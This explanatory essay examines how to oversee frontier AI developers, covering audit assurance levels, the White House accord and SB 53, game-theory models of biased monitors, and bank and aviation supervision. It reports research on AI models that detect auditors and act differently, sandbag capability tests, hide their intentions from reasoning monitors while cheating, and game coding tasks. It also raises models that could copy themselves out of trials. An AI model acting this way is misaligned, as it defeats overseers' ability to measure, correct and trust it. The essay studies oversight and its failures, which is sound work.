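A model may also behave differently because the user appears to be an auditor. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* on an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies AI models. Its researchers gave models the same tasks but varied the clues about who the user was. The differences were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to users who seemed to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user,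 but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

### How much would an auditor have to see?

Most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and products that anyone can use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors also need confidential information, and propose four levels of assurance. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word.

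| Level of assurance | Length | What the auditor sees | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Abilities that only a skilled tester could draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| Moderate | Months or more | Safety documents, samples of logs, some training data, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
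| High | Several years | All models and training data, and any decision or document the auditor asks about | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computer hardware, and premises at short notice | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

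Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance for all frontier developers and, as a near-term goal, moderate assurance for the most advanced ones. In January, they thought moderate audits could be ready by mid-2026. They were less sure about the higher levels, but said that if companies and funders invested quickly, high assurance might be possible by early 2027 and very high assurance by late 2027. The estimated costs are also very uncertain, but even several million dollars a year is not much for a company that builds frontier models.

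They also want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor might find that a model on sale refuses to help with cyberattacks, while the developer's own staff use a version without that safeguard. Even a correct finding can go out of date within days or weeks if the developer changes the model. The auditor should state which version and settings the finding covers, and withdraw it if either changes. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, much as Grossman's buyer does with a silent seller.

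The auditing games suggest these levels may overstate what an auditor could find. The team that failed in the 2025 game had roughly the access of a limited audit. The successful teams had the model's full training data, which the proposal gives auditors only at high assurance. But the blue team looking for sandbagging had more access than a limited audit offers, since it could examine the models' internal states, and it still did worse than someone who had run no tests.

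A company and its model can hide different things. A company might conceal a training run or a failed test, and auditors can look for evidence of either in computing records, emails and interviews. A model might conceal an ability or an aim that nobody at the company knows about. Staff could then answer every question honestly and still mislead the auditor. The four levels mainly describe how well an audit would detect deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even a high-assurance audit could miss unknown weaknesses in developers' alignment methods.

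### What companies do when auditors find something

An outside audit reduces risk only if someone acts on what it finds. In November 2026, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and independent evaluators had published since March 2023. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 pointed to a possible safety hazard in a particular model or company. The researchers judged 179 of these to be significant risks. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one led to binding action.

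These figures probably overstate how often companies do nothing. The study counted a response only if the company described it publicly and credited the evaluation. A developer might fix a flaw quietly to avoid telling attackers where to look, or might already have been working on it when the report appeared. Outsiders can't tell a quiet repair from no repair unless an evaluator repeats the test, which would require further access to the model and more funding. The Belfer Center compared evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for making repairs and checking that they worked.

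The study also suggests that paying auditors to be honest may not be enough. Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution once auditors reported more truthfully, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on the reports. The regulator could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off. Most evaluators of AI models have no regulator with such powers to act on their findings.

### California's law and the White House accord

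California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in 2025. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains that the law relies on developers to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them. It also gives public bodies the power to verify what the companies say. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

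SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any. In 2024, the governor vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year.

Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws, and say California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models. But if developers don't have to hire an evaluator, those with the most to hide may choose not to, and the state would then have the least evidence about them.

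The federal government has relied on a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use.
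2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

There were no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to hire by 31 December an external auditor "to monitor model safety". Each company will also aim to convene its board committee by 31 January 2027. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model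 safety’*.

| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Can the company drop the auditor? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Yes | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, trial | A lottery | A central pool | No | The plant and the regulator |
| SB 53 | The developer, if it wants one | The law leaves this open | The law does not prevent it | The public, through the developer's summary |
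| White House accord | The company | The company | Probably | A committee of the company's board |

The accord is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the reformed one, and weaker in one respect, because Gujarat's auditors at least sent their reports to a regulator. Mascellino mentions no right for the auditor to see particular records or to publish anything. A board committee may still be better than nothing, since directors who received a written warning can't later claim that nobody told them.

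In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have about as much access as its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove information that was confidential, legally privileged or dangerous to reveal, but it couldn't remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

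This would give auditors much more than the accord does, but Krywko's interviewees saw problems. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors who had a desk at the company and were invited to staff drinks would soon befriend the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, also expects the company's culture to capture auditors, and thinks companies would remove material from reports for commercial and political reasons. The proposal partly meets that objection by barring companies from removing material because it is unfavourable, but a company could still call an embarrassing detail confidential. An official or judge who could read the full report would be better placed than the company to settle such disputes.

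Chiodo also argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. This supports placing auditors inside the company, even though doing so risks their independence. A regulator might reduce that risk by rotating the auditors and having a separate team that has never met the staff repeat some of their tests.

### Are there enough independent auditors?

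Six large companies are looking for auditors before the end of the year. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise either by hiring a team of experts for a year or by paying for a brief review of a few documents.

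Some people are fairly optimistic about the supply of auditors. Accountants and security firms have spent decades working out how to examine a company's internal controls, and Desai suggests combining their experience with that of model specialists. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect a lead auditor to hire other organisations for the parts it can't do, such as information security, which already has many professional testers. There are also few frontier developers, so the first audits wouldn't require thousands of people. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than it could use, probably because it paid them enough to do the job properly.

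Others think suitable people will be very hard to find. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology, adds that AI tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to design. There is also little agreement about which risks matter most. Training more auditors won't solve these problems if nobody knows what to teach them.

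Independent auditors may be even harder to find than skilled ones. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but let other team members do so if they disclose it, because excluding everyone with shares might leave too few people. Job moves create similar ties. One author of the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another author now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. These moves show how often the same people move between companies, research and government, though they don't show that the advice in the report was biased.

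An auditor may also depend too much on a single client. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Suppose one firm audited all six companies that signed the accord, charged each the same and had no other clients. Each company would provide about 17% of its income, which is above both limits. To get each below 10%, the firm would have to earn more than 40% of its income elsewhere. A large accounting firm could do this easily, but a small organisation that specialises in frontier models would find it hard. The auditors who best understand the models may therefore be the ones who depend most on a developer's fees.

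Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, public registers of financial interests, and a body that oversees the auditors. They also want a way of paying auditors that doesn't make them dependent on the companies they audit, and hope to see progress by the end of 2026. They would require payment from another source only at high assurance. Gujarat's experience suggests that this requirement should come sooner. The old system there already limited how long an auditor could serve a plant and threatened bans for false reports, but auditors still tried to please the plants that paid them.

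Many of the people who give advice on audits would benefit from more of them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, as the article discloses. EY, a large accounting firm, published Smith, Link and colleagues' *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026), which advises directors on more active oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, and Edwards directs a consultancy. Their advice may still be right. Anyone can read the two-page accord and see whether it defines an auditor's independence, so Desai's commercial interest hardly affects her criticism on that point. It matters more when she recommends accreditation, since her firm already provides accredited services and new competitors might not.

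### Who checks the auditors?

In an AI version of the Gujarat system, every frontier developer might pay a fee into a common fund. A public body would choose each developer's auditor by lottery from an approved list and pay the auditor a fixed amount from the fund. If the auditor ran 500 tests, a second team might repeat 100 of them, chosen at random. Auditors who had skipped tests or softened results would risk losing part of their pay and perhaps future work.

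Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but only a handful of organisations may be able to audit a frontier model. With so few, a lottery would often assign an auditor to the same developer again, and everyone would know which auditors might be picked next. The lottery would still stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor. Security would be harder to arrange, since a developer would have to let people it had not chosen see some of its most valuable secrets.

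Repeating tests also wouldn't reveal a hidden ability that both teams missed. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that might help, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Auditing games make this possible for AI. A regulator could include a few models with known hidden behaviours among those it sends to auditors, and count how many of the behaviours they find.

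Suppose an auditor tested on 20 planted faults finds 12 and never raises a false alarm. An official who thought there was a 20% chance that a developer's model had a similar fault should lower her estimate to about 9% after a clean report from that auditor. She could also use such tests to compare auditors, or to find out whether letting them retrain the model improves their results. Without them, she can see an auditor's qualifications and fees but has little idea how much a clean report should change her estimate.

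The planted faults would have to resemble real ones. A behaviour that researchers deliberately put into a model may be easier to find than one that developed by accident, or harder if they trained the model to hide it well. Auditors could learn to recognise models from a public collection such as *AuditBench*, so the regulator would need new models. Researchers can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of, so even an auditor who found all 20 planted faults might miss a new kind.

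## How much authority should a weak overseer be given?

An auditor can only report what it finds. Another party, which may have aims of its own, has to decide whether a model may run and on what terms. Bergemann and colleagues, who designed the paired rewards for two rival agents, also asked how much power to give a weak overseer that is itself biased. They found that giving the overseer more power can leave the public worse off, even if the overseer sees the stronger party's faults perfectly.

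### Approving, limiting and rewarding

Suppose an AI agent buys electricity for a city every hour. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 gigawatt-hour, and only the agent can work it out. The agent's target is θ + b, where b is its bias. A weaker model, the monitor, can see b, perhaps by reading the agent's written reasoning. The monitor's target for the purchase is θ + w, where w is its own bias. The human's target is θ, and her loss is the square of the error.

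Before any of this happens, the human gives the monitor one of three powers:

1. It can approve or reject the agent. An approved agent buys what it likes. If the monitor rejects it, the city buys 0.5 every hour, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.
2. It can limit the range of orders the agent may place.
3. It can set the agent's rewards, by attaching a bonus or a charge to each possible order.

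Each power includes the one before it, because a range can contain every order or only 0.5, and a large enough charge works as a prohibition.

In Bergemann and colleagues' example, w is 0.1. The agent's bias is 0.3 with probability p, and otherwise zero.

| Monitor's power | What it does to an unbiased agent | What it does to a biased agent | Human's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | Approves it | Approves it | 0.09p |
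| Limit the range | Sets a minimum order of 0.2 | Sets a maximum order of 0.9 | About 0.0027 + 0.0607p |
| Set the rewards | Makes it buy 0.1 too much | Makes it buy 0.1 too much | 0.01 |

Approval is best for the human if p is below about 0.09, a limited range from there up to about 0.12, and reward-setting above that. The monitor corrects agents to suit itself, which still helps the human when biased agents are common, but when they are rare it mostly makes unbiased agents worse.

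The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because this monitor never rejects anyone. It approves whenever

(b − w)² ≤ 1/12 + w²

and both kinds of agent pass. The human would rather reject the biased agent, since it costs her 0.09 and the fixed order only 0.083. So when approval comes out best in this example, she is really doing best by having no oversight at all.

### Why a more biased monitor should have less power

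With p fixed at 0.05, the same formulas imply that the human should let the monitor set rewards if its bias, w, is below about 0.058, limit the range if w is between that and about 0.083, and only approve or reject if w is higher. A more biased monitor should have less authority because setting rewards lets it shift every order the agent places, whereas approving or rejecting gives it few chances to act on its bias.

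A monitor can still abuse the power to approve agents. With w at 0.1, it accepts agents that overbuy by as much as 0.41 but rejects any that underbuy by more than 0.21, whereas the human would set both limits at 0.29. Because the monitor itself leans toward overbuying, it is too lenient with agents that overbuy and too strict with those that underbuy.

Regulatory capture fits this model well because it moves w towards b. Suppose an overseer has come to share the biased agent's preference fully, so w is 0.3. If the overseer sets the rewards, every agent overbuys by 0.3, including those with no bias, and the human loses 0.09. If it can only approve or reject, she loses 0.09p. When one agent in twenty is biased, she therefore loses twenty times as much if the captured overseer sets the rewards.

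### A menu that keeps the monitor honest

The human can do better by writing the reward schemes herself and letting the monitor choose among them. Each scheme on Bergemann and colleagues' menu suits one possible bias. The scheme for a bias of 0.3 charges the agent 0.6 per unit, which exactly cancels the bias, so an agent with that bias buys θ.

A monitor with w = 0.1 would be tempted to pick the scheme for a bias of 0.2 instead, because the agent would then overbuy by 0.1, which is what the monitor prefers. To prevent this, every scheme also permits two absurd orders, such as buying 1.6 or selling 0.6, and forbids everything else outside the range from 0 to 1. The human sets the rewards so that the agent wants an absurd order only when its leftover bias pushes it past the end of the normal range.

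If the monitor picks the wrong scheme here, the agent does what the monitor wants whenever θ is below 0.9. Above 0.9 it jumps to 1.6. The monitor's expected loss is about 0.030, compared with 0.010 if it picks the right scheme. It therefore picks the right one, and the human gets exactly what she wants. She doesn't need to know w, only a limit w̄ on how large it could be. The absurd purchase has to exceed

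1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄)

which is about 1.56 when w̄ is 0.1.

This result is elegant but fragile, because the monitor must see b exactly. If it honestly misjudges b by 0.05 in either direction, the agent will sometimes place an absurd order, and the human's loss rises from zero to about 0.022. With the same mistakes, her loss would average only about 0.0125 if she let the monitor set rewards freely. The threat must also be real, so the human has to be willing to let the agent do something very bad. That may be tolerable for an order of electricity that she can resell, but nobody should permit a model to do something irreversible to keep its monitor honest.

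### Models that hide what they can do

In the cases so far, the monitor knows the agent's bias. Bergemann and colleagues also consider a human who has no monitor and must rely on capability tests. A model can fail these tests on purpose to seem weaker than it is, but it can't pass a test that is beyond it.

Suppose a weaker kind of purchasing agent can handle orders up to 0.7 and a stronger kind can handle orders up to 1. The human sets a maximum order after seeing the test results. Her ideal maximum for an agent with bias b is 1 − b, so a more biased agent needs a tighter limit.

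If strong agents have a bias of 0.1 and weak ones a bias of 0.4, the overseer's ideal limits are 0.9 for strong agents and 0.6 for weak ones. A strong agent that failed the test on purpose would get the tighter limit of 0.6, so it has no reason to fail. The test works as well as if the overseer could observe each agent's bias directly.

If the biases are reversed, she would like to limit strong agents to 0.6 and weak ones to 0.7, the most they can manage. But then a strong agent would gain by deliberately failing the test. To remove this incentive, the limit for agents that pass must be at least as high as the limit for those that fail. If the two kinds are equally common, her best option is to set a limit of 0.7 for everyone, as she would have done without a test.

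In a mixed case, where middling models are the most biased, the overseer should set the same limit for a range of them and relax it only for models that demonstrate high capability.

Nobody knows which case describes real models. The question matters because safety policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, quoted by Bergemann and colleagues, require stricter safeguards as a model's measured abilities rise. The same paper cites experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Strict safeguards for dangerous abilities still make sense, but a low score is weak evidence of low ability when the model had a reason to get one, unless the testers can get its best performance, as the British team did by retraining its sandbagging models. A company might also test its own model less thoroughly if a high score would bring it under stricter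 rules.

### Bans, licence conditions and taxes

The three powers that Bergemann and colleagues describe have rough counterparts in law, though the paper does not apply them to regulators. A legislature takes the place of the human, an agency takes the place of the monitor, and a developer takes the place of the agent. Approving or rejecting is like allowing or banning a model. Limiting the range is like setting licence conditions, such as which customers may use a model and for what. Setting rewards is like using taxes, subsidies and liability.

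An agency that could tax any conduct at any rate would have more authority than one that could only ban conduct, because it could steer almost everything a company did and could ban things by taxing them heavily. Legislatures rarely give agencies that much freedom. They usually set tax rates themselves and leave damages to the courts, which makes sense if they worry about the agency's bias.

But a power to reject can grow broader in practice. The US executive order of June 2026 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as the law firm Spencer Fane notes. *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that, the same month, an export-control order from the Commerce Department had already forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models. The White House then asked OpenAI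 to restrict GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, and its chief executive told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer.

Officials had in effect moved from rejecting one company's models to limiting the range of another's. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best products will probably accept conditions that no law imposes. In July, a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But the following month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the government had still not published its framework.

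So a legislature that wants a possibly biased agency only to approve or reject must also stop it from bargaining. It could require published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed letting the government block releases, and even internal training or use, that pose an "unacceptable risk", with a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide which AI models reach the market* (2026) objects that Amodei does not define unacceptable risk, and that the administration has already made arbitrary decisions against his company after the two fell out over the use of its technology.

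That objection describes an overseer biased against a company, but people who worry about capture fear one biased in its favor. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. According to ARI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published blueprints for federal legislation. A company that helps to define "unacceptable risk" could bias an agency without any contact with its staff. The model implies that an agency biased in either direction should have less discretion. But a weak agency also leaves dangerous AI models uncorrected, so limiting its discretion is only a good idea when such models are rare or the agency's bias is large.

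### Letting companies choose their own rules

A regulator can also try to learn what a company knows by offering it a choice. In 1982, the economists David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out how to regulate a monopoly whose costs the regulator can't see. Suppose each unit costs the company either $4 or $6 to make. If the regulator simply pays whatever cost the company reports, a $4 company will say $6. She could instead offer two contracts:

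- Make 100 units for a total of $500.
- Make 50 units for a total of $300.

A company that spends $6 a unit would lose $100 on the first contract and break even on the second, so it takes the second. A company that spends $4 a unit makes $100 on either, so an extra dollar on the first would lead it to choose that one. The regulator can then tell from the choice which company she is dealing with. To learn this, she has to leave the low-cost company a profit of $100, and she buys fewer units from the high-cost company to keep that profit down.

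Menus work only if the options are worth different amounts to different companies. Bergemann and colleagues study a case where this condition fails. The human doesn't know an agent's bias, any agent can pass for any other, and she can offer only different sets of permitted actions. They show that a single limit for everyone then does at least as well as any menu, as long as the biases are not too large. Every agent would take the loosest option on a menu, and the most biased would gain the most from it. If biases of 0.1 and 0.4 are equally likely, the best single limit is about 0.71.

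In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, the economist Roland Fryer argues that AI regulators have the problem Baron and Myerson studied, because they often can't observe a company's true costs, motives or daily conduct. He says he is working with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms that were better than people at choosing on merit, because the legal risk wasn't worth it. In 2026 he proposed a menu of regulatory tracks. In a two-track version, a company could either open itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, or keep its secrets and pay for all the harm it causes.

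Suppose a regulator lets developers choose between paying for the harm they cause and being audited in return for lighter rules. A safe developer expects to cause $20 million of harm a year and a risky one $100 million. An audit costs $10 million, and a company pays a further $200 million if its audit reveals a serious danger. The safe developer chooses the audit. The risky one prefers to pay for its harm only if an audit has more than a 45% chance of revealing the danger. If the chance is 40%, the audit option costs it $90 million on average, so it chooses that and gets the lighter rules too. The regulator therefore still needs to be able to recognise a dangerous model. The scheme also depends on developers knowing how risky they are, and a company still learning what its own model can do may not know.

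*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar choice. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would attract both safe and risky companies. Risky companies may value it more because they have more lawsuits to fear, so the scheme depends even more heavily on the certifiers rejecting them.

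### Can the overseer see the bias?

In the three-powers model, the monitor sees the agent's bias, b, exactly. A monitor that knew only the probability p that an agent is biased would be much less useful. If it set rewards to suit the average agent, the human's expected loss would be 0.01 + 0.09p(1 − p). This is lower than the loss under simple approval only when more than a third of agents are biased, compared with about one in nine for a monitor that can see b.

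The evidence that a monitor can detect bias in a model's written reasoning is mixed. Bergemann and colleagues suggest reading that reasoning, but they also cite research in which training a model against such a monitor taught it to hide its intentions while it kept cheating. Another study they cite found that coding agents often gamed their tasks without writing down any plan to deceive, so a monitor that checks for stated intentions would miss them.

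A regulator can usually guess what a company is inclined to do, but not how far it will go. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes regulators who must infer compliance from a model's behaviour on a limited set of tests, because trade secrecy often protects other information about the model. Incidents could reveal more, but only if companies report them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Act's reporting duty has key limitations, and cites a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal as an example of the risk of underreporting.

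### Who pays for the rewards?

Bergemann and colleagues assume that the human can give rewards as large as she likes without giving anything up. That is reasonable for training scores, but rewarding a company takes money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that a regulator can raise investment in safety with subsidies, and suggests financing them by taxing the businesses that build on a model. It also warns that overly strict rules might drive the model's provider out of the market. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether frontier developers will be "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay for the harm they cause, and whether the industry is too big to fail. If a government would rescue a developer after a disaster, the threat of liability is weaker still.

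Taxes and liability can fail even when companies are able to pay. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies developers who disagree with the public about how dangerous their products are. Suppose a release is worth $10 million, and the public thinks it has a 20% chance of causing $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $20 million, so the developer should not release. But if the developer thinks the chance is only 5%, it expects to pay $5 million in damages and goes ahead. Quadruple damages would stop it, but they would also stop a developer whose model everyone agrees has only a 4% chance of causing the same harm. That developer would expect to pay $16 million for a $10 million release, even though the expected harm is only $4 million. The regulator can't set the right rate for each developer because she doesn't know what either believes.

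Guerreiro and colleagues show that approval in two stages avoids this problem without requiring the regulator to know what the developer believes. The regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or require a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, she uses the results to decide whether to allow a wide release or require withdrawal. They compare this with Anthropic's voluntary restricted release of Mythos in April 2026. Their earlier paper of the same name, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), found instead that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone, and that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the ideal.

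The newer result suits a weak overseer because she can rely on evidence about the product instead of judging the company. But the regulator in that result weighs risks exactly as the public does, so she has no bias of her own. A limited trial also has to reveal the danger without causing it. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, but much less plausible for a model that behaves well until it has many users, or one that could copy itself out of the trial.

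## Can the weaker party close the gap in knowledge?

Debates, audits and reward schemes mostly try to work around the overseer's ignorance. An overseer can also try to learn more. A regulator can keep its own specialists close to a company for years, and a human reviewer can ask an AI model to point out mistakes. Governments have supervised banks, nuclear plants and aircraft makers closely for decades, with some bad failures, while research on AI-written criticism is only a few years old.

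### Supervisors who stay with one company

Regulators watch banks and nuclear plants more continuously than an ordinary inspector would, who visits, checks conduct against the rules and leaves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives some inspectors permanent offices at the power plants they oversee. In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important US banking groups. These teams read internal reports, some of them daily, and regularly met managers to ask how they had reached particular decisions.

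Supervisors can also demand changes before a bank breaks a specific rule. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2020) describes the Federal Reserve's process. A supervisor who thinks a practice is unsafe usually begins with a confidential notice. The bank writes a plan to fix the problem, which supervisors approve and track. If the bank is too slow, supervisors can make the dispute public, fine the bank, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers.

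This arrangement gives supervisors information they lack and, over time, builds their expertise. A supervisor who has followed one bank for three years knows whose forecasts tend to be too optimistic and which manager will answer candidly.

### Do closely supervised banks take less risk?

Supervisors spend the most time on the riskiest banks, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. Hirtle and colleagues avoided this problem by matching similar banks from different Federal Reserve districts and comparing them. The largest banks in each of the twelve districts get more of its supervisors' time than their size and risk would explain, and one of these banks may closely resemble a bank that ranks much lower by size in another district.

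The banks that ranked near the top had steadier earnings and 15 to 25% lower rates of bad loans. A 20% increase in supervisors' hours was associated with a 9 to 10% fall in earnings volatility. These banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. The reduction in risk was larger in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage.

Hirtle and colleagues can't rule out other explanations, such as weaker competition for the leading banks in a district. They also can't tell which of the supervisors' actions helped. They suggest that a bank's own risk managers may get more influence when supervisors take an interest in their work. If so, supervising an AI developer might help even when the supervisors understand less than its safety staff, because the supervisors' attention would give the safety staff more influence.

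An office move that resulted from internal politics provides better evidence about cause and effect. In 1983, the regional supervisor of savings and loan associations (lenders that specialised in home loans) in five southern and south-western states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 people in the regional office's supervision division quit. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and together they had almost 500 institutions to supervise.

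The rules stayed the same, but supervision didn't return to normal for about two years. In that time, the affected lenders raised the share of their assets in risky property by about 7 percentage points. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to look better capitalised. More of them later failed, and their failures cost taxpayers more. Similar commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, didn't show this pattern, so the local economy probably wasn't the cause. Kandrac and Schlusche found that the extra risk-taking stopped after the authorities brought in examiners and supervisors from other parts of the country.

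A separate staff of examiners also checked the lenders' books for technical compliance, with no authority to question what a loan was worth. Most of the examiners stayed through the move, but the number of examinations fell sharply. The episode therefore doesn't show whether checking rules without judgement achieves little or whether there were too few examinations.

Both studies concern banking, where supervisors know the signs of trouble. Risky property loans appear in a lender's accounts, and bad ones eventually produce losses. An AI supervisor would have no equally reliable measure of danger, so the studies are better evidence that supervision restrains a company than that it would reveal what a model can do.

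### Supervising a frontier developer

Wills proposes a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, ask for more when something worried them, and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might do little more than spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

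They would also learn about unannounced models that a developer uses internally, which rules tied to a product's release can easily miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, similarly argue that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision is justified only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The last is the most doubtful. Supervisors could discover that a company had shelved an embarrassing test, but they might fail, as the British team did, to tell which models were hiding their abilities.

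Staffing is less of an obstacle than it seems. Giving each of the six companies that signed the White House accord a team as large as the Federal Reserve's would take 90 to 120 people. Britain's AI Security Institute already has about that many technical staff. For its American counterpart, a small division of the Commerce Department, a hundred specialists at $300,000 a year each would cost three times its budget. Financial regulators often cover such costs by charging the companies they supervise.

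Recruitment is harder because governments rarely match the industry's pay. Wills hopes that public service and the chance to make important decisions will attract good people anyway. A regulator can also borrow staff from companies, but von Knebel warns in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that temporary help may leave the regulator more dependent unless it finds a way to retain what those staff know.

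Closeness also makes capture more likely. Supervisors work largely in private, see the same people every week and have wide discretion, the kind of power that a biased overseer should not have under Bergemann and colleagues' model. Bank regulators guard against capture by moving supervisors between firms every few years, making them wait before taking a job with a firm they oversaw, and examining the same issue at several firms at once so that a lenient team stands out.

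The evidence on officials who later join the industry is mixed. According to von Knebel, some studies find that companies prefer to hire officials who were tougher than average, which gives officials a reason to learn the job well. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later take industry jobs become friendlier to the industry in their final year. Long waiting periods before officials can join the industry would reduce that temptation, but they would also deter some of the specialists an AI regulator most needs.

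### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A regulator can also let the company's own experts do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done this for more than 50 years. Selected employees of an aircraft maker test its designs and certify on the agency's behalf that they meet the rules. The agency is supposed to check the new and safety-critical features itself.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor set off the software on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

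*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. The Columbian quotes the Transportation Department's inspector general as finding that Boeing had all 91 by March 2017, when the FAA certified the aircraft.

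A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing had followed the established process for certifying the 737 MAX. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight control software, until after the first crash.

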